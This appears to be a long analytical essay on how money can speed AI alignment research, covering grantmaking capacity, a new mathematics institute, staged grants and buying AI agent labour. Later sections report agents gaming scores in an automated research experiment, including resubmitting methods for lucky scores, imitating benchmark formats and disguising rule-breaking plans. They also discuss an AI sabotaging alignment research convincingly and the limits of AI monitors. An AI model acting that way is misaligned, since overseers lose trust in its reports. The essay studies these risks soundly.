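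Coefficient Giving approved the institute's first $10 million in funding 12 days after the two sides first spoke. The institute will begin its first semester in January 2027, about four months after its founding. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that it plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for that semester to work alongside people who develop advanced models. Seminars and working groups will teach them the existing theory, much as in a university department. They will publish through blogs and lecture notes when peer review would be too slow, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*.

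A semester-long visit is an inexpensive way to avoid the cost of changing subject that Myers measured. A professor can try alignment for a few months without giving up a permanent job, and those who like it can stay. But many may go home just as they become useful. Thirty visitors who each stay four months provide ten years of work in total, and they will spend much of that time learning.

Mathematicians may also have growing reasons to move into alignment research. Tsimerman expects AI to surpass professional mathematicians at their current work very soon, and a mathematician who agrees would expect to give up less by leaving pure mathematics. Many of his colleagues disagree. Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at a conference that July, and many were optimistic about what AI would do for their own research, at least in the near future.

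It is too early to tell whether the recruitment has worked. In November the institute was hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other subjects, according to Jackson's interview in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (*Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*). None of the coverage that autumn gave the number of people hired. The opening semester should show whether the institute has reached its first target of at least 10 mathematicians.

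The institute hopes to grow to as many as 100 people by September 2027, which will take more money as well as more mathematicians. At $500,000 a post, $10 million would support 20 people for a year, and 100 people would cost $50 million a year. The institute was still looking for other funders in November.

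## Whether there are enough people to choose and oversee projects

A donor with $100 million for alignment research still has to find projects worth funding, or pay someone else to find them. Most large donors leave this to grantmakers, who work for a foundation or advise several donors. Since late 2025, staff at Coefficient Giving have warned that grantmakers are scarcer than money.

### What grantmakers do

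Much of a grantmaker's work is assessing proposals, and a single call may bring in 500. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* divides the assessment into how much good a project would do if carried out well, and whether its staff are likely to manage that. Because applicants have reason to exaggerate, grantmakers also talk to applicants' former colleagues and to independent experts.

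Grantmakers can also change a proposal. Julian Hazell, who made grants at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years, writes in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that he could ask applicants to expand one part of their work, cut another or aim higher. Some renewals are very quick because the funder already knows the organisation. Others take longer because the grantmaker helps plan an expansion or find senior staff. After making a grant, a grantmaker may talk to the recipient as rarely as once a year or as often as every other week.

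In "active" grantmaking, the grantmaker works out what the field lacks, sketches an organisation that could provide it, looks for a founder, and helps the founder get started. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that this takes far more staff time per dollar than handling applications or renewals, with most of the extra time going into strategy and finding the right person. If a $10 million renewal takes two weeks and a new $10 million organisation takes six months, including time spent on candidates who say no, one grantmaker can move 13 times as much money through renewals as through new organisations.

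Coefficient Giving does this slower work because funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support, as it explains in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*. It closed a call for proposals on AI governance partly to free staff to search for founders, so people with ordinary governance proposals lost one way to get funding.

A grantmaker's encouragement can also turn a small request into a large project. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Jake Mendel, who makes technical grants there, describes a request from a researcher, Jason Gross, for $10,000 of computing. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and a colleague $1 million to attempt something bigger, and they founded Theorem, a company that works on mathematically verifying software. They say they would probably not have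 aimed so high without the grant. Theorem later raised money at a high valuation, which reflects investors' opinion of the company but doesn't show how much it has done for safety.

### How many grantmakers there are

Hazell estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He calls this a low-confidence estimate that took him 20 minutes. Including managers, advisers and people in related jobs raises his estimate to 70 to 90. Muehlhauser says that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

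| Yearly grants | Average per grantmaker, if there are 30 to 60 | Grantmakers needed at $30 million each | Grantmakers needed at $100 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $17–33 million | 33 | 10 |
| $10 billion | $167–333 million | 333 | 100 |

On these figures, the existing grantmakers are roughly enough to handle $1 billion a year. At $10 billion, the field would need at least 40 and perhaps 300 more grantmakers. It would need even more if they spent most of their time looking for founders, since that moves less money per hour.

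According to Mendel, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made $40 million of grants in 2024 and expected to make more than $140 million in 2025, when it had three grant investigators, or about $47 million per investigator. The number of staff had also tripled within a year, and the team thought its impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If so, the returns on its grants did not fall as spending rose. But the team was judging its own grants, and most of them were too recent to have produced much.

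Both Hazell and Muehlhauser had reasons to stress the shortage. Muehlhauser was advertising jobs on Coefficient Giving's AI teams. Hazell had left Coefficient Giving a few weeks before he wrote and was about to join the Astralis Foundation, a smaller funder, but he encouraged readers to consider working at either. 80,000 Hours heard similar complaints from other major funders, though it discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

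One reader of Muehlhauser's post doubted that grantmakers were scarce. If about 1,400 people work in AI safety and 50 make grants, each grantmaker is responsible for only 28 people, or about three average organisations. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that it would be better to count the people who could join the field if someone funded them. This is a fair answer if grantmakers do bring people in. Another reader therefore wanted much more evidence that active grantmaking works, and suspected that a field with plenty of money and few strong applicants might do better to move some of its grantmakers into research.

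### Why money should wait for staff

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, objected to Muehlhauser's claim that without enough grantmakers, millions of dollars "will just sit in an account for another year". Alexander could name five organisations that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use:

- Palisade Research, Apollo Research and METR, which study what advanced models can do and how they behave
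- MATS, the training programme
- Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI

He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires temporary assessors for its applications. These assessors, who have sometimes included Alexander, have often been in the AI safety community for a while but don't need years of professional experience. They investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars to organisations like these, mainly because they seem good and short of money. Alexander argued that if this works, it must be easy enough for Coefficient Giving to do too, and that if the work is too hard for temporary assessors, the fund is doing harm and should stop. He could not see how the fund could be doing good while Coefficient Giving begged for grantmakers and all five organisations still lacked money.

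Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money:

- It may want support from several funders, and money from funders other than Coefficient Giving is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's funding bar.
- It may have found new uses for money since its last grant, and Coefficient Giving cannot recheck every grantee every few months.
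- It may be waiting in a queue for staff to consider a renewal or expansion.

Alexander's information might also be out of date, because an organisation he thought was short of money might recently have had a large grant approved. Another commenter noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five organisations, most of them within the past year.

The funding bar resolves Alexander's dilemma, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund can do good with grants that Coefficient Giving would reject. But it also weakens the claim that a shortage of staff is the constraint, because hiring more grantmakers would not lift those projects above the bar. A high bar is also hard to reconcile with unspent money, since holding the money is better than making a useful grant only if the funder expects to find a better use for it later.

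An organisation can also have a funding gap because it wants several funders, and Coefficient Giving would not close that gap by hiring more staff. Coefficient Giving argued in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that extra funders would help to build a more effective coalition.

Queues and outdated assessments do come from a shortage of staff, but Alexander's objection is strongest here. The organisations he named are well known, and a month or two of a temporary assessor's time costs very little compared with $10 million. Coefficient Giving could also let trusted grantees draw, say, an extra 20 percent without a new investigation. One reader suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of Muehlhauser's reasons applied to each applicant. That would take little time, and the fund could then avoid applicants that Coefficient Giving seriously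 doubted and help those stuck in Coefficient Giving's queue.

Muehlhauser thought the new staff would probably spend most of their time on strategy and finding founders. By contrast, as far as he knew, the Survival and Flourishing Fund does little besides respond to applications. Alexander's five grants would total $50 million, which is 5 percent of $1 billion and 0.5 percent of $10 billion. Temporary assessors could distribute that money quickly, but they would soon run out of familiar organisations to support.

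### Whether funders are too selective in hiring

Coefficient Giving seems to have plenty of candidates. It extended the deadline for its 2026 jobs because too few people had applied, but a rejected applicant later posted an email in which Coefficient Giving said it had received over 1,500 applications. It often hires fewer people than planned. Several readers asked why it didn't make offers to the next-best candidates if each unfilled job left tens of millions of dollars unspent.

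Mendel explains that his team wants people who could succeed as researchers, but most of them prefer to do research. Some strong researchers also lack other skills the job requires. Muehlhauser has hired people straight from university who directed a lot of money within 18 months, so training a grantmaker need not take long. But he adds that managers' time is scarce, which limits how many newcomers each team can supervise.

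The right hiring standard depends on how much worse the next-best candidate would be and how much help they would need. Suppose a manager can grant $50 million a year, and a weaker recruit can grant $30 million but does only 70 percent as much good per dollar. The recruit's grants then do as much good as $21 million of the manager's. If supervising the recruit takes a fifth of the manager's time, the manager grants $10 million less, so the net gain is equivalent to $11 million. If the recruit instead does half as much good per dollar and supervision takes 30 percent of the manager's time, there is no net gain.

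Coefficient Giving hasn't published anything that shows which case is closer to the truth. Mendel also expects a much lower standard to have "diffuse long-term negative effects", but he admits that his team may have made the wrong choice. A funder could find out cheaply through part-time or temporary jobs, giving a promising candidate $200,000 to distribute before trusting them with $20 million.

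### Moving more money with the same staff

Funders can also make each decision faster. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. If a grant takes too long, the project may never start. Catherine Brewer, who makes grants there, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and already had other job offers. She thinks they would probably not have founded their organisation if the grant had come later.

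Fewer reviewers will catch fewer mistakes. Suppose one proposal in ten is a mistake that the investigator has missed, and each reviewer has an even chance of noticing it. With two reviewers, $25 million of every $1 billion in proposals goes to bad projects, and with one reviewer, $50 million does. If dropping the second reviewer lets the same staff get through 10 percent more proposals, they fund $90 million more in good projects and $30 million more in bad ones, which is still worthwhile if a bad grant only wastes money. If a bad grant could also start a political backlash or discredit a promising line of research, a second reviewer might be worth the delay.

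The clearest example of the new speed is Coefficient Giving's $10 million grant to Jacob Tsimerman's institute, approved 12 days after the first conversation. The Long-Term Future Fund took a median of 29 days to respond between January 2022 and April 2023, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, although its grants averaged about $37,000. Tsimerman's institute planned to open in January, so it might have lost a semester if the grant had been delayed by a few months.

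A funder can easily confirm in 12 days that Tsimerman is an outstanding mathematician. It is much harder to tell whether he can run an institute or choose problems that matter for alignment, and his Fields Medal is little evidence of either. Deciding quickly was less risky because the $10 million was only an initial grant, and Coefficient Giving can see how the first semester goes before deciding whether to pay for more.

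Larger grants save staff time too. Resolution got its $160 million six weeks after it first spoke to Coefficient Giving. The Long-Term Future Fund would have had to make more than 4,000 grants of its average size to give as much. But a single error can waste a great deal of money, and small projects may get less attention. A funder that considered only large grants would have missed MATS, which received its first grant, of $250,000, in 2019, when it was a side project with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff.

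Funders can also give money to people outside their own staff to distribute. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave FAR.AI $12 million to pass on to academics and independent researchers. But FAR.AI is also short of assessors. According to its *Grantmaking* page, it considers only researchers nominated by experts because it has limited capacity to evaluate applications itself.

Working researchers could supply some of the missing judgement. A critic of Coefficient Giving replied to Mendel that most of its grantmakers lack the technical understanding to recognise work on the hardest parts of alignment. The critic had sent Coefficient Giving a list of about ten people who might do better, many of whom were unwilling to leave their jobs but interested in making grants part-time. If a hundred such people each had $1 million a year to give, they would distribute $100 million a year. But someone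 who knows a small field well enough to judge it also knows many of the applicants, and may favour friends or their own approach. The original funder also still has to choose these grantmakers and check how they spend the money.

Conditional payments, like the last $52 million of Resolution's grant, save work at the start but create more work later, when someone has to decide whether the grantee has met the conditions. They also make it harder for the grantee to offer permanent jobs. Resolution's condition depends partly on hiring, which is easy to check, but a research group can hire everyone it wants without making progress on alignment.

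### How funders learn whether grants worked

Alignment research has no agreed measure of progress, so a mistake can go unnoticed for years. Coefficient Giving expects each dollar it spends on global health to do at least 2,000 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It doesn't apply this standard to AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours, grantmakers in AI safety mostly rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants.

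A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once proposed comparing projects by how many "micro-dooms" they prevent, where one micro-doom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. The manager later concluded that these estimates are so difficult that funders mostly have to make qualitative guesses. Even a rough estimate would make funders state how much they expect from a grant, but nobody could check it afterwards by counting the catastrophes prevented.

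Public assessments of past grants are few and limited. For *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) searched public information for results from the fund's early grants, without contacting many people. Many recipients had little presence online, so he often couldn't tell whether they had produced nothing or hadn't published their work. He shared his assessments of individual grants with some of the fund's managers but left them out of the public version.

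*Review of past grants*, a later assessment by an outsider, found public reports of what the same fund had paid for but few of the results. One example was a $100,000 grant in July 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI system that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, the reviewer could find no mention of the game online. Failure is fairly easy to see in a public education project like this one, but an outsider would count an alignment research grant as a success if it produced several papers, even if they turned out to be useless for making advanced AI safe.

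Funders know more about their grants than outsiders do, but they don't always check how those grants turned out. One fund manager planned to evaluate past grants mainly when the same people applied again. People whose projects failed may be less likely to reapply, so the funder could end up with too favourable a view of its own judgement. Some grants are also hard to discuss in public. In the 16 months that Bergal and colleagues covered, 52 grantees asked the Long-Term Future Fund not to publish reports on their grants. Hazell writes that many of the most impressive successes he knows of are sensitive, and advises readers who need more evidence to ask grantmakers privately.

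Even with perfect records, funders would need time to learn who chooses well, because a few grants may produce most of the benefit. Suppose one grantmaker picks an outstanding project 4 percent of the time and another 2 percent. After 50 grants each, the better grantmaker would have found two outstanding projects on average, and the worse one would have found one. But the worse grantmaker has a 26 percent chance of finding at least two by luck. It may also take years to recognise which projects were outstanding. MATS, for example, had five fellows when it got its first grant and more than 600 alumni seven years later. If funders save time by making fewer, larger grants, they will have fewer results to learn from.

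Funders might choose projects better if they published their criteria. The former head of an advocacy group that several AI safety funders had rejected wants them to score applications against written standards, as American programmes for homeless people do. Scoring would make it harder for grantmakers to favour familiar kinds of work without noticing, and applicants would know what to aim for. But a funder that gives points for papers or experienced staff first needs to know that these lead to safer AI, which is harder to check than how many people a shelter houses. It would be more useful for grantmakers to write down what they expect each large grant to achieve within two years, and later publish how those predictions turned out. Donors could then at least see which grantmakers are good at predicting hiring, research output and whether AI companies adopt a method.

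## Whether money can buy research done by AI systems

Donors who want more alignment research have mostly had to find more people to do it. AI labour, meaning research done by AI systems and paid for through usage fees or rented computing power, could change that. A donor can have a thousand copies of a model working within a day. The copies don't need mentors or visas, and paying for more of them doesn't push up researchers' salaries. If their research were as good as a person's, only the supply of computing power would limit how much donors could buy. The easiest problems would still run out, but the shortage of researchers would matter much less.

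OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of OpenAI's research staff was using more than $600 a day of work by AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor), at the prices customers pay. One in ten used more than $7,000 a day. Over 250 working days, those rates come to $150,000 and $1.75 million per person. If 1,000 alignment researchers elsewhere (an invented number) used as much, the total would be $150 million or $1.75 billion a year. The field could therefore spend more than its present budget on AI labour without hiring anyone, though it is less clear how much progress the money would buy.

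### Grants that grow with results

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research has proposed a way to find out. In *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, he asks funders to promise in advance that they will pay for AI labour on a very large scale if small trials go well. His example has three stages:

| Stage | Computing and AI usage | Staff and other costs | What the group must show to get more |
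|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | $3 million | $2 million | Safety improves as spending on the method rises |
| Expansion | $10 million | $4 million | Four more measurements with little or no fall in returns |
| Full scale | $100 million | $8 million | Still no fall in returns, for a possible $1 billion |

The trial would last a year, but the second and third stages might be only a few months apart. Companies could apply as well as nonprofits, provided they spent the money only on the agreed project. Every recipient would have to publish enough detail for others to repeat the work.

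At full scale, the $8 million for staff and other costs would pay for about 16 people at $500,000 each. Total spending would be almost $7 million per person, so the plan could use a lot of money despite the shortage of researchers. Funding projects in stages also limits the losses. If ten groups received the first grant, three the second and one the third, the programme would cost $200 million, and more than half would go to the project with the best evidence.

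The plan depends on having a good measure of safety. Hobbhahn suggests counting the distinct, clearly dangerous concepts that an automated search finds inside a model, with a human expert confirming the danger. One reader pointed out that even a well-aligned model may contain such concepts, because it has to recognise bad behaviour. The same reader thought a $100 million grant should solve a noticeable part of the whole problem, and wasn't sure that a high score would mean it had. Hobbhahn accepts that groups may improve the number without improving safety, and would take it as a sign to stop the programme if that kept happening.

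He considers monitoring the most obvious candidate. One set of agents can invent ways for a model to misbehave while another improves the system that detects them, and the detection rate provides a score. His own organisation does this research and is building a product around it, so he knows the subject but also has a stake in it. He is much less confident about conceptual research, such as working out how a model might come to deceive its developers. He finds current models surprisingly bad at it and expects many early grants for it to fail.

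The observer who put the money available for AI safety at almost $100 billion is more cautious. The observer says AI labour might absorb nearly unlimited sums during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, but calls this very uncertain. AI labour could also prove important even if donors don't find good uses for $10 billion of it. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson also expect hiring to stop being an obstacle once AI can fully replace human workers, and they give the falling price of AI labour as one reason to delay spending.

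### How much faster research could go

AI systems can't yet do everything, and the work that people still have to do limits how much they can speed up a project. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and 20 of those days need a person. If AI systems do the other 80 days' work ten times faster, the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if they did that work instantly, the project would still take 20 days.

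In general, if a share h of the work still needs people and AI systems do the rest a times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1/(h + (1 − h)/a)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

| Share that needs people | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
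| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If the human share is 20 percent, making the AI systems another ten times faster speeds up the project by only about a third. Halving the human share would do more, raising the speed-up from 3.6 to 5.3 even if the AI systems got no faster. A donor might therefore achieve more by paying for tools that help people check results quickly than by paying for more agents.

Running several projects at once doesn't remove the limit. A researcher who starts another project whenever the agents take over could finish five in 100 days, but each would still need 20 days of the researcher's own time.

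AI labour could also make researchers more valuable. If agents help everyone in the field produce 3.6 times as much, a new recruit adds 3.6 times as much as before, and donors can justify paying more to find one. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. It expects those tasks to become the important bottlenecks, with computing power as another constraint.

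Nobody has measured h for alignment research as a whole. Experiments in 2026 suggest it is small for some problems and large for others.

### Problems that come with a score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weaker model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers spent a week adapting four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

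The agents' methods worked less well on other tasks. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, and the second-best made coding performance worse. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, who give the technical details of the same experiment in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. They found no improvement beyond random variation. They suspect that they applied the method badly, but also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data the agents work with.

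A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to work on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the existing research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes, and used the score to choose its next attempt.

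The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved all of them. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and didn't let the agents copy answers from a stronger model. For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

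For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours and earned $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in usage fees. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their ideas after seeing the results and the researchers couldn't. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which favours lucky measurements. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved a score by three points, the highest score would still be about eight points too high. The researchers also may not have been the strongest in the field, since people at frontier companies might have had more time and better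 resources.

The experiment also found that 30 runs that began with a researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. For problems of this kind, people may have little to contribute once they have defined the failure and built the benchmarks.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the unfinished model scored 65 percent on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The test covered only the ten chosen failures, and nobody checked whether the improvement would last through extensive further training. But this test is closer to what alignment researchers need than the experiments on small models, because the model being corrected was slightly more capable than the one doing the research.

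These experiments cost too little to show how to spend $100 million. That sum would pay for more than 5,000 repeats of the April experiment, but the field doesn't have 5,000 alignment problems with trustworthy scores. For this reason, Wen and colleagues expect evaluation design to become the main bottleneck. Each problem also needs more than one benchmark, because Chen and colleagues found that agents that optimised for only one produced methods that failed on others. Larger sums might go to studying harder failures that appear only when a model works on its own for days, because each test would take much longer.

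### Research without a score

Much research has no score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ too much from the data a prediction model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of usage credit and a separate budget for processors to write a paper good enough for the conference. One of the original authors then graded the result.

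The graders gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1, both clear rejections. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, had managed all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. Their early hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after five hours.

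The agents also used criticism badly. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders later found. But the agents usually responded by adding caveats or claiming less, and neither went back to try a fundamentally different approach.

More money would probably not have fixed either paper, because both agents spent less than half of their usage credit. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the full $3,000 in just over two days and still produced a weak paper with many of the same faults.

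Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. But the unspent credit and the agents' failure to change course don't depend on the graders' opinions. The agents produced better work when allowed to reason for longer, so newer models may do better, and the group plans to test several.

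OpenAI reports faster progress in its own research. Its agents' success rate rose between January and July, and it says it now has an automated "research intern" that can complete well-defined tasks under human direction. But over the same period, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' work.

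These figures don't measure how much human work remains, because an intervention could be anything from a typing correction to the idea that rescued the project. OpenAI also counts 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work, but this measures how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved. OpenAI sells the agents it was assessing, and it relied on an AI system to judge success.

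### Why safety is hard to score

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks, which have clear tests of success, from "fuzzy" ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Capability research has many crisp tasks, because a developer can change a model and see whether it solves more problems. Alignment researchers can count how often today's model deceives people in a test, but they can't safely give a much more capable model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does. They therefore have to judge whether results from tests and weaker models will still hold.

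People make mistakes in such judgements too, but in other sciences later experiments usually correct them. In alignment, a false conclusion could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Bowkis and colleagues think mistakes by AI systems would be especially hard to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Agents also make mistakes that a human colleague wouldn't, such as naming a test file in a way that reveals to the model what it is being tested for.

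Copies of one model may also share blind spots. Suppose ten safety tests each have a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5 percent chance that every test relies on the same false assumption, the chance that all of them miss it is at least 5 percent. A donor could pay for a thousand more tests built on that assumption without bringing the risk below 5 percent.

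None of this requires an AI system to be working against its developers. A system that was working against them could deliberately do poor research on aligning its successor while making the results look convincing. Carol N argues in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026) that giving a later AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment would amount to letting it take over. She would rather buy more AI labour now, while people still have some control over it.

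Even today's agents need checking. An automated monitor in the August experiment found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others had imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a plan that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues excluded all 39 attempts, but the reviewer that confirmed the cheating was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8. If that model has trouble recognising some kinds of cheating, the true rate is higher. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

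Human checks reduce the speed-up. In the 100-day project, ten extra days of checking would lower it from 3.6 times to 2.6 times. Donors who skipped the checks would get more results but have less reason to believe them.

### Whether outside buyers would add anything

AI companies can buy this labour themselves. Anthropic has already run both large experiments, and OpenAI says the automated AI researcher it wants to have by March 2028 could also work on alignment. Hobbhahn's $100 million is about 0.14 percent of the computing and infrastructure commitments that Anthropic has due within a year, so a company that wanted a programme of that size could easily pay for one.

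Whether companies will want to depends partly on how they divide their computing power between safety and other research. They may also prefer problems that affect their products. Outside money is more likely to add something if it goes to problems the companies neglect, or to people who check the companies' safety claims. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* proposes a duty to publish, which would also help because every company could then use the results.

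Researchers outside AI companies may not need much more computing power. According to one account from 2025, they rarely feel short of it, while researchers inside the companies say they benefit greatly from having plenty. Technical fellows at MATS can receive up to about $760 worth of computing power per working day. That is slightly more than OpenAI's median researcher uses on agents, but OpenAI's staff also have computing power for their experiments.

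People may also plan only the experiments they think they can afford. The 2025 account suggests that outsiders probably hadn't imagined what they could do with far more computing, and offers a rough guess that they could usefully spend about $100 million a year on it. Another supporter of automated safety research outside the companies thought the main obstacle was the software needed to organise the agents, which could take more than two years to build. If so, donors could start by paying engineers, and most of the spending on AI labour would come later.

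Donors can't buy access to every AI system. An outside group would need Anthropic's cooperation to repeat the experiment on the unfinished Claude Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited what the model could do in advanced AI research. If companies keep their best AI research systems for themselves, donors will be able to buy plenty of AI labour, but not from the best systems.

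### Missing the problem or speeding it up

Some critics would give very little to such research even if outsiders had all the access they wanted. One commenter on a forum for donors argued that experiments on today's models can't address a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in ability after which methods that worked on weaker systems stop working. The August results don't resolve this objection, because a model 4.7 times larger is still fairly ordinary. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap, since agents have nothing to optimise until someone has discovered a failure and built a test for it.

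If the commenter is right, most experiments by human researchers have the same weakness. AI labour might then be more useful for theory, because a computer can check a formal proof. People would still have to judge whether the theorem applies to real AI systems.

AI systems that are better at research would also speed up capability research, possibly more than alignment research. Suppose people still have to do 10 percent of capability research but 30 percent of alignment research. If AI systems did the rest ten times faster, capability research would go 5.3 times as fast and alignment research only 2.7 times as fast. Developers would then reach dangerous levels of ability sooner, and alignment researchers would have made less progress by that point.

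Donors can reduce this risk by paying for alignment work rather than better general-purpose agents. Using existing agents to run more deception tests doesn't make them better at building powerful models. Hobbhahn's proposed grants for conceptual research are riskier, and he admits progress there could carry over to capability research. He argues someone will probably automate such research anyway, because most leading companies' plans for aligning very powerful AI depend on it. He still wants these recipients to be careful about what they publish and to shut down a project if it helps capabilities more than alignment. The caution about publishing conflicts with his rule that every recipient must publish enough for others to repeat the work, so a funder would have to decide before making the grant which condition takes priority.

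## What money cannot speed up, and whether to spend now or later

Even unlimited researchers and AI labour would have to wait for some results, because many research steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose an alignment team trains a model for three months, studies how it misbehaves, and designs the next training run around what it finds. Four rounds take a year. A bigger team could try ten training methods in each round instead of one, but it couldn't design the second round before the first had finished. This kind of work is called serial, as opposed to parallel work, which people can divide up and do at the same time.

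Extra people still help with a serial problem if they try different routes to the answer. *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?*, an online essay, quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects new people to bring a solution closer because some routes are shorter than others, but "not necessarily very much, and not linearly". Suppose each team follows its own route to the end, and any route is equally likely to take any length of time between 5 and 15 years. One team would need 10 years on average. The fastest of four teams would finish in about 7 years on average, the fastest of nine in about 6, and the fastest of 99 in just over 5.

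Some experiments also have to wait for more capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares research on their alignment risks to "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". A research budget ten times larger in 2023 wouldn't have made those models any more informative.

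### Trading researchers for years

The essay on funding and regulation gives a rough way to compare people with time. In its simplest form, the model is

P = T × Lᵏ

where P is progress, T is the number of years available and L is the number of trained researchers. The exponent k shows how much of the extra effort is duplicated. If k is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year. The essay's figures imply a k of 0.5, so twice as many researchers make only 41 percent more progress, while twice as much time still doubles it.

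If the field has two years left and wants to do three years' work, it has to multiply the number of researchers by 1.5^(1/k).

| k | Researchers needed | Salary budget needed if pay has to rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times as many | 2.3 times as large |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 2.9 times |
| 0.5 | 2.25 times | 5.1 times |
| 0.25 | 5.1 times | 26 times |

The last column assumes that a 10 percent pay rise attracts 10 percent more researchers, so the salary bill grows with the square of the number of researchers.

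Nobody has measured k for alignment, and the essay calls its estimate very rough. The formula is also too optimistic about very large teams. With k at 0.5, it implies that a hundred times as many researchers could do ten years' work in one year. That is impossible if the work consists of forty three-month training runs, each of which depends on the one before.

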